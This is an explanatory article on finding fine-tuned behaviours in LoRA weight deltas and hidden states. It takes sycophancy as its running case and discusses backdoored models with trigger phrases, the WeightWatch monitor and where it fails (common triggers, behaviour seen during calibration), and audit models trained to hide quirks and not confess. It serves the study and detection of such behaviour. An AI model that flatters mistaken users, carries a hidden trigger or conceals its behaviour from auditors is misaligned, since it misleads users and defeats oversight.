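# Finding a fine-tuned behaviour in weight changes and in hidden states

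## What are a weight delta and a behaviour direction?

Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training in which a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text is trained on a smaller set of examples. A developer might use it to make the model answer legal questions or keep to a certain tone. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which are the numbers inside it, and can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. For example, it can affect sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user even when that makes the answer less accurate.

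Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, and it then agrees with users who are wrong. When a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the starting model corrects the mistake, but the fine-tuned model agrees. The two models differ only in their weights, so the weight difference must account for the change in behaviour. Researchers look for this change both in the weights and in the vectors that the model computes while it processes text. Both searches tend to produce a "direction", but a direction in the weights is quite a different object from a direction in those vectors.

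### The weight delta

The weight delta is the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, and each matrix W turns an incoming vector x into an output Wx. For a single matrix:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(start)

For the same input, the fine-tuned output differs from the original output by exactly ΔW·x, and Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, build a method for monitoring fine-tuned models on this identity. (Inside a real model the input usually shifts too, because fine-tuning has also changed the earlier layers.)

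Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, point out that the delta then has as many entries as the model, which for GPT-3 means 175 billion. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, keeps the original weights frozen and restricts each delta to a product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B is d_out × r and A is r × d_in, where the rank r is much smaller than either dimension. This reduces the number of trainable values from d_in·d_out to r(d_in + d_out) (*Bayesian-LoRA*, 2026). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, the number falls from about 16.8 million to 65,536. The pair B and A is called a LoRA adapter. Implementations usually also multiply BA by a constant, which changes the delta's length but not its direction.

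A starts out random and B starts at zero, so the delta itself begins at zero. But two runs with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) begin with different A matrices, and this will matter a good deal when it comes to comparing runs. The factors are also not unique. For any invertible r × r matrix R, the factors BR and R⁻¹A have the same product as B and A, so *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) warns that directly comparing one run's A with another's can mislead. The safe objects to compare are the products BA, or the subspaces that the factors span. (A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions.)

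### Hidden states and the residual stream

At every layer, a model computes a vector called the hidden state, or activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word). In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the hidden states form a running sum, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream by applying a linear map to it, and writes to the stream by adding the output of another linear map. In an attention layer, the query, key and value matrices (W_Q, W_K and W_V) read from the stream and the output matrix (W_O) writes to it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

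Elhage and colleagues also note that the residual stream has no privileged basis, which means the model would behave exactly as before if the stream were rotated and every matrix that reads from or writes to it were rotated to match. So there is no general reason to expect sycophancy to line up with a single coordinate, and it could lie along any vector in the space. A behaviour direction in hidden-state space is such a vector. For sycophancy, the claim is that hidden states sit further along it when the model is about to agree with a mistaken user than when it is about to correct one. A common way to look for this direction is to train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on hidden states.

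### What a single update does to an input

Singular value decomposition (SVD) connects the delta to these vectors. It writes any matrix as a sum of ranked parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u vectors all have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another, and so do the v vectors. The singular values σ are never negative and run from largest to smallest. An adapter of rank r has at most r parts. Applied to an input x, one part gives

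σuvᵀx = σ(v·x)u

The dot product v·x measures how far the input x points along v. The update multiplies this number by σ, scales u by the result, and adds it to the output. This is why v is usually called the input or "read" direction and u the output or "write" direction.

For example, if σ = 5, v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (0.8, −0.6), the update is a matrix with rows (2.4, 3.2) and (−1.8, −2.4). For the input x = (2, 1), the dot product v·x is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the update adds 5 × 2 = 10 units of u, which is (8, −6). Multiplying x by the matrix gives the same answer. The input x = (4, −3) is longer, but the update adds nothing to it because v·x = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

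As a simplified picture of the running case, v might detect that the user has asserted something false, and u might push towards agreement. A real delta has many parts, and no single part has to match a behaviour a person would name. In the example, u and v are at right angles, so finding the read direction doesn't help find the write direction. Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves the matrix unchanged, so researchers usually compare singular vectors by the absolute value of their cosine.

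Which vectors can be compared with hidden states also depends on the matrix they come from. The attention output matrix and the last matrix of each feed-forward (MLP) block write directly into the residual stream, so their u vectors use the same coordinates as the hidden states. Zhong and Raghunathan analyse only these two matrices for that reason. The query and value matrices read from the residual stream, so their v vectors use its coordinates, apart from a normalisation step, while their u vectors are in internal spaces of the attention layer.

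### Two spaces with one word between them

Weight space has one coordinate per parameter. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained adapters on the query and value matrices of all 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Flattened into a single vector, each weight delta has about 352 million entries, while a hidden state in the same model has 3,072.

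A direction in weight space specifies a change to all the weight matrices at once, and moving along it produces a different model. A direction in hidden-state space is a vector that can be added to the hidden state at one layer, for one token. The two directions have different numbers of entries, so we can't take the cosine between them. Comparing them requires an intermediate object, such as the singular vectors of one matrix, or the shift in hidden states between the original and fine-tuned models on the same text.

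Turning a hidden-state direction into a weight delta is also difficult. Paul tried it for refusal and sycophancy by computing differences between contrasting hidden states and writing them into LoRA matrices without any training. The resulting models produced incoherent text at every strength he tested, so his four sycophancy adapters can't replace a model that learned sycophancy through fine-tuning.

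### Cosines, angles and overlap

The basic measure for comparing two vectors in the same space is their cosine, a·b divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Rotating the space does not change the cosine, so the lack of a privileged basis does not affect the comparison.

Two random vectors in d dimensions are almost never exactly perpendicular, but their cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. That is 0.016 for a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions and 0.00005 for Paul's flattened deltas. Rotating both vectors together doesn't change their cosine, so we can assume that one lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the squared cosine averages 1/d.

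Subspaces need a little more. Principal angles start with the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other, then repeat the search at right angles to the pair already found. If the columns of U_a and U_b are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two k-dimensional subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of U_aᵀU_b. Subspace overlap averages the squares of those cosines:

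overlap = ‖U_aᵀU_b‖² / k

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of all squared entries. Overlap is 1 when the subspaces coincide and 0 when every vector in one is perpendicular to every vector in the other. Its chance level is k/d, because a random unit vector has on average k/d of its squared length inside any given k-dimensional subspace, by the same symmetry as before. For two random 8-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, that is about 0.002. Hu and colleagues use this measure to compare LoRA runs and plot two random matrices as a control.

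Overlap does not fully describe how two subspaces are related. Two planes that share a line and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5, and so do two planes in four dimensions whose principal angles are both 45 degrees. The full list of angles distinguishes these cases. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on maths solutions with several training methods and compared the top ten write directions. Between supervised fine-tuning on all the solutions and on correct solutions only, the median smallest angle was 6.7 degrees and the median largest was 36. Between supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers), the median smallest angle was 54.6 degrees and the median largest was 90. Even for random subspaces, the smallest angle is below 90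 degrees, because it is measured between the best-matched directions. Its cosine is roughly 2√(k/d), which gives an angle of about 80 degrees for matrices of this size, so supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation do have something in common, though not much.

### Why a cosine of 0.1 can mean little

In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 between two vectors is more than six times the typical chance value, and would easily be statistically significant for a single pair. But the vectors are still 84 degrees apart. The shared component accounts for 0.1² = 1% of a vector's squared length, so removing it leaves 99%.

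Searching makes things worse. Paul compared the directions found by linear probes with singular vectors of the deltas, over all layers, adapters and singular-vector indices, and the largest absolute cosine was about 0.098. One random pair in 3,072 dimensions would give about 0.018. The largest of ten thousand random pairs, however, would come to about 0.07. (These were also u vectors of query and value matrices, which do not belong to the residual stream in the first place.)

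Two adapters can have a cosine above chance and still share almost no effect. In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) trained adapters for the same tasks on seven image models with the same architecture but different pretraining. The mean absolute cosine between different models' adapters was 0.00134, about six times the chance level of 0.00021. But adding the sum of the other six models' adapters to a model raised its accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points on average, compared with 30.21 points when the sum included its own.

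Conversely, a tiny cosine does not show that two deltas do different things. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained 150 adapters on one language model, each on a different Wikipedia article. The average cosine over all 11,175 pairs was 0.0066. Random vectors the size of one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would give about 0.0002, but that is the wrong baseline for LoRA, because early in training each delta contains only the part of the gradient that passes through the r input directions in its random A. Two random sets of r directions overlap by r/d_in, so even two adapters driven by identical gradients would have a cosine of only about 0.0018 in this set-up. The observed average is nearly four times that, so the adapters have something in common even though they are nearly perpendicular.

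### Distinguishing, causing, recurring

Someone who calls a vector "the sycophancy direction" could mean that it distinguishes sycophantic fine-tunes from others, that it causes the sycophancy, or that it recurs when someone repeats the training. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

Paul's results are a clear example of distinguishing. He trained one group of adapters to prefer harmful answers and another to prefer unhelpful ones, using the same settings for both. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, produced an axis in weight space that separated the two groups perfectly. But conversations about harm and conversations about help also differ in topic and wording, and the axis might reflect those differences instead. Similarly, if the agreeable answers used to train sycophancy are also shorter, a direction for short answers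 will sort the fine-tunes just as well.

A causal claim takes an intervention. Zhong and Raghunathan use their write directions both ways. For monitoring, they measure the cosine between a hidden state a and a direction u and flag unusual values, which would work equally well if u merely accompanied the behaviour. For steering, they remove the component along u:

a(steered) = a − (a·u)u

With u = (0.8, −0.6) from the earlier example and a = (10, 5), the dot product is 5. Subtracting 5u from a gives the steered state (6, 8), which has no component along u. If the model then stops agreeing with mistaken users, and removing a random direction doesn't have this effect, that is some evidence that u contributes to the behaviour.

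Whether a direction recurs across training runs depends heavily on which objects one compares. Nikolich and colleagues ran the same training with two seeds, and the cosine between the full deltas was only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. The cosine was 0.99 between the top write directions but 0.07 between the top read directions. For two rank-1 updates, the cosine between the matrices is the product of the write (u) cosine and the read (v) cosine. Since 0.99 × 0.07 is about 0.07, the difference in read directions is enough to account for the low cosine between the full deltas. Nikolich and colleagues trace this difference to the random starting values of A. Blending the two deltas did not notably raise the loss, and they treat the two runs as the same solution.

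Some recurrence across seeds can also come from the shared training setup. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) analyses a simplified model of LoRA training in which every run on the same starting weights, task and data follows the same initial gradient. Each run then has a positive component along one common direction, whatever its seed. The argument does not extend to the final result of training with a practical optimiser, but it suggests that a direction that recurs across seeds on the same data may be specific to that data set rather than to the behaviour. Testing this requires a second data set that teaches the same behaviour.

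## How low-dimensional are fine-tuning updates?

A search for a sycophancy direction is more likely to succeed if fine-tuning changes a model in only a few ways. Many papers call fine-tuning low-dimensional, but they use the term for three different claims. Some mean that a model can learn a task by training very few numbers, some that a single weight delta has a few strong directions, and some that many fine-tunes share one small subspace. These claims rest on different experiments, and one can be true without the others.

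### Learning a task with few trainable numbers

The oldest version goes back to Li and colleagues, who in 2018 defined the intrinsic dimension of a training problem as the number of independent variables it takes to solve it. Nobody can compute this number exactly for a large network, so they estimated it by training networks inside random subspaces, as Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023) explain in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*. The method starts by listing all D weights of the model in one long vector θ. A researcher then draws a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, where d is much smaller than D and the columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and writes the weights as

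θ = θ(start) + Pz

The starting weights and P stay frozen, and training adjusts only the d numbers in z. The researcher repeats this for different values of d. The estimated intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models in 2020. BERT-base, which has 110 million weights, needed a d of only 1,861 to learn to classify whether two sentences are paraphrases.

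A simplified case shows why a random subspace can contain a solution. Suppose good weights only have to satisfy c linear equations. Substituting θ(start) + Pz gives c equations in the d unknowns of z, and for almost any P these have a solution once d is at least c. With 1,000 weights and 10 equations, nearly every random 10-dimensional subspace contains a solution. The loss of a real network isn't linear, but this case suggests that the intrinsic dimension reflects how many conditions a task imposes more than where the solution lies. Two random 1,861-dimensional subspaces of BERT's weight space have an overlap of about 0.00002, and training can succeed in either. So finding that sycophancy training had an intrinsic dimension of 2,000 would not identify any particular 2,000 directions.

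Zhang and colleagues looked for a subspace specific to each task. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base in the ordinary way on eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark. They saved the weights after every pass through the data and, for each layer, stacked 32 of these checkpoints into a matrix (64 for the largest task). The SVD of this matrix gives the directions that span the weights' path during training. Starting again from the original model, they trained only its coordinates along these directions, 32 per layer. (For stability they averaged 16 sets of coordinates, which adds trainable numbers but no dimensions.) BERT's average score was 81.2, compared with 82.1 for full fine-tuning, 72.5 for random subspaces of the same size, and 69.8 when these layers stayed frozen.

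This is less surprising than it looks. Thirty-two checkpoints can't span more than 32 dimensions, whatever path training took, and they include the end of a run, when the model had already learned the task. The embedding and classification layers also stayed fully trainable, so the model had far more trainable weights than 32 per layer.

The transfer results are harder to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on each task in a seven-dimensional subspace built from the other seven tasks, and the average score was 76.5, compared with 70.8 for eight random directions. Directions that help with one task therefore tend to help with others. This is some evidence that the tasks share structure, but it also means the directions are less specific to any one task.

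Since then, LoRA has made it routine to train in a small part of weight space, and researchers have also begun to measure the deltas that unrestricted training produces. Those deltas are not low-rank. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) cites two such results. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that updates from full fine-tuning need 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank to hold 90% of their energy (the sum of their squared entries). Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that updates from reinforcement learning and preference tuning have 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. Both results are compatible with the intrinsic-dimension experiments, because a few thousand numbers can be enough to learn a task even though ordinary training, which can change every weight, spreads its changes much more widely.

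### The strong directions of a single update

How widely an update spreads also depends on how one measures it. Strictly, the rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, and after full fine-tuning hardly any are exactly zero. Researchers therefore use softer measures:

- The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest.
- The energy rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy. Direction i holds a share pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ².
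- The entropy effective rank is exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, it comes to exactly k.
- The stable rank is Σσᵢ² / σ₁², or 1/p₁. It depends only on the share of the energy in the top direction.

These measures can give very different values for the same matrix. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. All 100 pass the threshold, the energy rank is 81, and the entropy effective rank is about 88. But the top direction holds 100 of the total energy of 199, so the stable rank is 1.99. Someone could therefore call the matrix diffuse based on the threshold count, or say it has about two directions based on the stable rank.

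To interpret these values, Altaf compares them with the stable rank of a random matrix of the same shape. In an m × n matrix of independent random entries with variance 1, the squared entries add up to about mn and the largest singular value is about √m + √n. The stable rank is then close to mn/(√m + √n)², which for a square matrix is a quarter of the maximum. Even pure noise therefore has a stable rank far below full rank, so a low value means little without this comparison.

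Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, separately on four datasets: 10,000 instructions with answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with the words within each article scrambled. The optimiser settings and the number of training tokens stayed the same. The noise baseline is the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over 168 attention and MLP matrices. The first four rows are percentages of the maximum possible rank.

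| Measure | SFT update | Scrambled-text update | Pretrained weights | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 97.3% | 94.1% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6% | 74.5% | 84.6% | 92.8% |
| Energy rank | 54.1% | 44.0% | 59.0% | 71.6% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 4.2% | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Energy in the top direction | 4.2% | 9.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% |

The SFT update looks almost like noise by the threshold count, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and its top direction holds about seven times as much of the energy. Both descriptions are accurate because the update has a few strong directions followed by a long tail of weak ones. The threshold is also rather arbitrary. Counting singular values above 10% of the largest, instead of 1%, lowers the SFT update to 79% of full rank, while noise stays at 96%.

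The update is still spread over many directions. The top direction holds 4.2% of the energy, so the top ten can hold at most 42%, and reaching 90% takes more than half of all the available directions. Keeping only the ten strongest directions of a full fine-tune like this one therefore discards most of the update's energy.

Comparing an update's stable rank with that of noise is also a weak test. Pretrained weights have a lower stable rank than noise, and the difference between two unrelated models can too. Altaf subtracted the main released version of the OLMo 2 1B base model from the released fine-tuned model, which had come from a different checkpoint. The cosine between the two sets of weights was 0.00, yet their difference had a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, almost the same as the 8.0% of the real update. This mistake can be detected by checking the cosine between the weights,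 but not by measuring the rank of their difference.

Rounding also causes a problem for anyone working with released checkpoints. Most developers store them in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant bits of each weight. The DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B changed the weights by less than half a percent. In the difference between the stored checkpoints before and after that stage, 39% of the entries are exactly zero, and only 13% of the directions are stronger than anything rounding alone could produce. Many of the directions in a threshold count may therefore be rounding error.

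The content of the training data made little difference. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the stable rank was 9.7% for instructions, 9.3% for Wikipedia and 9.4% for code. The scrambled text, from which a model can learn little beyond how often each word occurs, produced the most concentrated update on both models, so a concentrated update is not evidence that the model has learned something coherent. On SmolLM2-360M, a single direction held 21% of the scrambled-text update's energy. Altaf tested whether this update mainly pushes the model towards frequent words, but the top directions of the instruction and code updates also aligned with word frequency in the later layers, so the greater concentration remains unexplained.

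LoRA updates can be far more concentrated than any of these. Lion, Zhang and colleagues (*PoLAR*, 2025) trained rank-32 adapters for Llama-2-7B on several sets of commonsense questions and found stable ranks close to 1 in many layers, in absolute terms rather than as a percentage of a maximum. In one MLP output matrix the stable rank was 1.06, so one direction held 94% of the energy. The product of two random factors of that size would have a stable rank above 20. For a rough comparison, Altaf's instruction-tuned query matrices, the most concentrated type on Qwen, have a stable rank of about 29.

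When the top singular value dominates like this, every row of the delta is close to a multiple of the top read direction v₁. All the outputs of the update then depend on nearly the same combination of inputs, and differ only in size and sign. The delta is almost a single read direction paired with a single write direction, which seems ideal for finding a behaviour direction, but this concentration comes at least partly from LoRA itself. Lion and colleagues regard it as wasted capacity. Their method, PoLAR, writes the delta as two matrices with perpendicular columns and a small scaling matrix between them. For the same layer and data, the stable rank was 5.49 with PoLAR and 1.06 with LoRA, and PoLAR did better than LoRA on their benchmarks. The number of strong directions in an adapter therefore doesn't depend on the task alone.

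### One subspace for many fine-tunes

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim, proposing that networks with the same architecture end up in the same small subspace at each layer, largely regardless of their starting weights and training data. The paper covers more than 1,200 models. Its analysis of 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct, each for a different language task, bears most directly on fine-tuning updates.

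Kaushik and colleagues apply principal component analysis to the stored factors A and B separately, one layer at a time. Each of the 500 adapters has rank 16, so stacking the rows of A gives 8,000 vectors, each with 4,096 entries where the matrix takes the residual stream as input. They subtract the average vector first and treat B the same way. They report that 16 or fewer directions hold most of the information in every layer, and their plots show the explained variance falling steeply after the first few components. If the 8,000 vectors were independent noise, the top 16 directions would hold only about 1% of the variance.

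Reconstruction tests give better evidence. Kaushik and colleagues projected adapters onto the shared subspace and ran the model with the projected versions. In one test they held out nine tasks, computed the subspace from other adapters, and scored the answers by their word overlap with reference answers (Rouge-L). The original adapters scored 73.7. The projected versions scored 55.8 with a subspace computed from 50 other adapters, 66.1 with 150, 71.9 with 250, and 72.3 with 450. So most of what a new adapter contributes to its task seems to lie in directions that other adapters also use.

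Their control for the Mistral adapters is weaker. They removed the leading directions and repeated the reconstruction with the next ones in the ranking, and performance dropped sharply. But principal component analysis ranks directions by how much variance they capture, so the leftover directions would reconstruct the adapters worse in almost any collection. The control shows that the leading directions matter, but not how much sharing to expect from 500 adapters that have only their training set-up in common. A comparison with random or deliberately mismatched adapters would address that better.

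The runs may share a starting point. If all 500 began with the same random A and training moved it only a little, the stack would contain nearly the same 16 vectors 500 times, and the analysis would return about 16 directions whatever the tasks were. Kaushik and colleagues do not rule this out in their own analysis, and for the training details they refer to Brüel-Gabrielsson and colleagues, who made the adapters in 2024. A shared A could not be the whole explanation, though, because B starts at zero in LoRA, and the scores kept rising well beyond 50 adapters, which would have been plenty to find a repeated A. Kaushik and colleagues also acknowledge that their results describe the stored factors and not necessarily the products BA.

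Their results on complete models are less informative about updates. For a set of 50 fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B models, they decompose the full weights and subtract only an average vector, not the pretrained matrix. In the seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that Altaf measured, the update was only 1 to 13% of the size of the weights. Decomposing the full weights of the 50 models is therefore likely to recover mostly their shared pretrained structure.

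This objection doesn't apply to nine ResNet-50 image classifiers, because each one started from its own random weights and learned from a different data set. When Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt five of them from subspaces computed from the other models, keeping 80% of the variance, average accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 81.0% for the originals. However, the vectors in that analysis are small image filters, with nine numbers for a 3 × 3 filter. Models can share a subspace much more easily there than in the 4,096 dimensions of a Mistral layer. The mathematical part of the work bounds the error in estimating a shared subspace, but they note that it does not imply that a small one exists.

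Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't help much with finding sycophancy. A subspace that works for 500 different tasks captures what those tasks have in common, and the fine-tunes differ in their coordinates within it. Kaushik and colleagues list the limited interpretability of these directions as a limitation. Projection onto the subspace could also remove a side effect of training, such as agreeing with mistaken users, while the task score stays high.

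### Why a small subspace is not yet a behaviour

Two of Altaf's experiments compare updates that affect a model differently but look alike by these measures. In one, Altaf trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B with direct preference optimisation on 10,000 pairs of better and worse answers. A control run used the same pairs, but with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half of them, so that there was no overall preference to learn. On about 190 held-out pairs, the first model preferred the better answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, which is chance. The stable ranks of the two updates were 5.3% and 5.5% of the maximum, and their top directions overlapped about as much as those of two runs on the unswapped pairs with different seeds. Learning the preference made almost no difference to the shape of the update, but this is one small model that learned a fairly weak preference,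 and a stronger one might show up more clearly.

In the other experiment, Altaf built an update for the base version of Qwen3-0.6B with the same singular values as its real post-training update but random directions. The real update turns the base model into the released chat model, which solves 64.5% of a set of school maths problems. The base model solves 59.5% when its prompt includes worked examples, and it solved 5.8% with the random-direction update added. Every rank measure above depends only on the singular values, so each gives the same result for both updates.

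The same test weakens Wu and colleagues' 2025 argument that post-training is superficial because it barely changes the entropy effective rank of a model's full weight matrices. In Qwen3-0.6B, the real update changed that rank by 0.13%, and the destructive one changed it by only 0.48%. The rank can therefore stay almost the same even when the model's behaviour changes greatly.

In the running case, this leaves the size of the sycophancy subspace unknown. Suppose the sycophantic model came from an adapter with a stable rank of 1.06. The dominant direction might carry the agreement with mistaken users, or it might carry the tone and length of the training answers, with the agreement somewhere in the remaining 6% of the energy. A low intrinsic dimension would not settle the question, because it only shows that some small set of numbers is enough for the whole training task. Finding the adapter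 inside a subspace that it shares with hundreds of others would not settle it either. None of the three kinds of low dimension shows by itself that a particular behaviour occupies a small subspace, because all three can be established without measuring the behaviour.

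## What can be read from the weight delta of a single fine-tune?

Rank measures don't show what an update does, so any clue must come from the singular vectors. Zhong and Raghunathan interpret these with WeightWatch, which needs the starting model, the fine-tuned model and a large supply of ordinary conversations, but no training data.

Developers often publish a model's weights without its training data. Methods that search hidden states then work poorly, because they need examples of a behaviour that nobody knows to look for. In one model with a secret trigger phrase, principal component analysis of the hidden states separated prompts with the phrase from those without it when the sample included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10.

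### How WeightWatch works

1. In each layer, subtract the starting weights from the fine-tuned weights for two matrices: the attention output matrix and the last matrix of the MLP block.
2. Apply SVD to each delta and keep the 20 strongest write directions u, which makes 40 per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For every token, take the cosine between the hidden state after the layer and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values.
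4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.
5. To steer the model as well, remove the component along the flagged direction from the hidden states for the rest of the answer.

The third step is possible because both matrices write to the residual stream. But the cosine is measured against the whole hidden state, not just the update's contribution ΔW·x. Other layers and the original weights can also add components along u, so a high cosine doesn't prove that the update caused it.

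If the monitor tracks t directions and has seen n − 1 ordinary inputs, the chance that the next input from the same source causes a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. This is because the new input's value along each direction is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n, so it sets a new maximum with probability 1/n and a new minimum with probability 1/n. Zhong and Raghunathan monitor 29 layers of Llama 2 7B, leaving out the last three for numerical stability, which gives 1,160 directions. After 45,000 conversations the bound is about 5%, or about 10% because they keep separate ranges for the user's tokens and the assistant's. The measured rates are much lower, probably because a single odd input tends to set new extremes along many directions at once.

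### Backdoors and unlearned topics

A backdoor is a hidden rule planted during training. In these experiments, the model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of a topic. The table gives the share of relevant inputs that WeightWatch had flagged by the end of the model's answer, and its false-positive rate on ordinary conversations.

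| Fine-tuned models | Flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA backdoor, any one of three triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning backdoors, three trigger types | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoors from poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Harry Potter unlearned | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Hazardous biology and hacking unlearned | 36.2% | 0.74% |
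| Harmful content unlearned | 95.4% | 0.90% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the backdoor results as 93 to 100% across all nine set-ups, but the second row does not fit that range. Two of that model's three triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges already included them. Retraining with rarer triggers raised the share caught from the prompt alone to 53%, up from 27%, but the share caught by the end of the answer reached only 69.7%.

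Looking at separate directions helps, compared with using only the total size of the change. A simpler monitor, which flags inputs whose hidden states differ most between the two models, caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts on the five models with poisoned feedback. It also flagged 39 to 85% of harmful prompts without a trigger. Safety training had changed these models too, and a monitor that uses only the total size of a change can't distinguish safety training from poisoning. Subtracting the starting weights also matters. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights without subtracting them, detection was perfect on two of the five models and no better than chance on another.

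The steering results were mixed. On the model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, steering restored about 26% of the lost score on a biology test with the usual ranges and 77% with tighter ranges, which raised the false-positive rate to 8.5%. Steering had little effect on the Harry Potter model. When asked about the giant spider Aragog, the model originally said it came from a "Harry Huggins" story. After steering, it named the right series but gave R. L. Stine as the author.

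Backdoors are a favourable case for this method. In the full fine-tuning runs, about half of the 1,252 training examples contained the trigger, so the backdoor was a large part of what the model had to learn. Triggers are also rare in ordinary text, whereas the mistaken statements that prompt sycophancy are common in conversations with chatbots. If the fine-tuned model agrees with such statements during calibration, its agreement becomes part of the normal range and the monitor won't flag it.

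### Reading the directions of released models

For common behaviour, Zhong and Raghunathan look instead at the conversations that reach the extremes of each direction. They ran the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on a million conversations. They then had GPT-5.1 summarise ten conversations from each extreme in at most ten words, and searched the summaries for keywords.

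Emoji appeared in the summaries for 26 of Qwen's directions, but only one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. If these counts reflect behaviour, Qwen should use emoji most often. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. So the directions contain some information about behaviour, although OLMo, with the fewest emoji directions, used emoji far more often than Llama.

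Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7% of the OLMo training data that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, but no direction's summary mentioned politics. They suggest that this data may not have changed the model's behaviour. That is possible, but the summaries could also have missed a change. For one Llama direction, for example, two of the ten sampled conversations were about Chinese politics, including the most extreme one, and the other eight covered programming, Japanese grammar and other subjects. The ten-word summary mentioned only sentences breaking off partway.

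Many summaries describe punctuation, list numbers or word endings. The keyword searches covered about a hundred topics and styles but nothing like flattery or agreement with the user, so we can't tell from them whether any of these directions is related to sycophancy.

### Is the strongest direction the behaviour?

The clearest backdoor direction that Zhong and Raghunathan display separates triggered from untriggered prompts cleanly, but ranks only twelfth by singular value in the delta of its matrix. A singular value measures how large the update's output would be for an input exactly along v, and real inputs may rarely lie there. A weaker component that every triggered prompt activates can therefore matter more. Keeping 20 directions per matrix allows for this, but it also means that successful detection is not evidence for the top direction in particular.

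A direction can also track the trigger without tracking the behaviour. In the full fine-tuning runs, the backdoor formed at around step 250, but WeightWatch already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100 for two of the three trigger types, and 71 to 84% for the third. The backdoor may have been partly formed by then, or the early layers may have learned to mark the trigger before the later layers learned to make the model comply. In the running case, a direction for "the user has stated an opinion" would be just as easy to mistake for one that makes the model agree.

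A more direct test is to keep only the top direction and see what is left of the behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides suitable models for this test. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden quirks, such as flattery or deferring to the user, along with smaller Qwen 3 14B versions. Half of the models learned their quirk from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. A second round of training then taught each model not to confess. Each round produced its own LoRA adapter, and the finished model uses the sum of the two.

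In *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026), Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues reduce each of these deltas to its strongest component. They had noticed that most matrices in one Qwen adapter had a stable rank between 1 and 2. They guessed that the strongest component encoded the quirk and the weaker ones encoded the training not to confess. If so, the reduced model should still have the quirk but admit to it.

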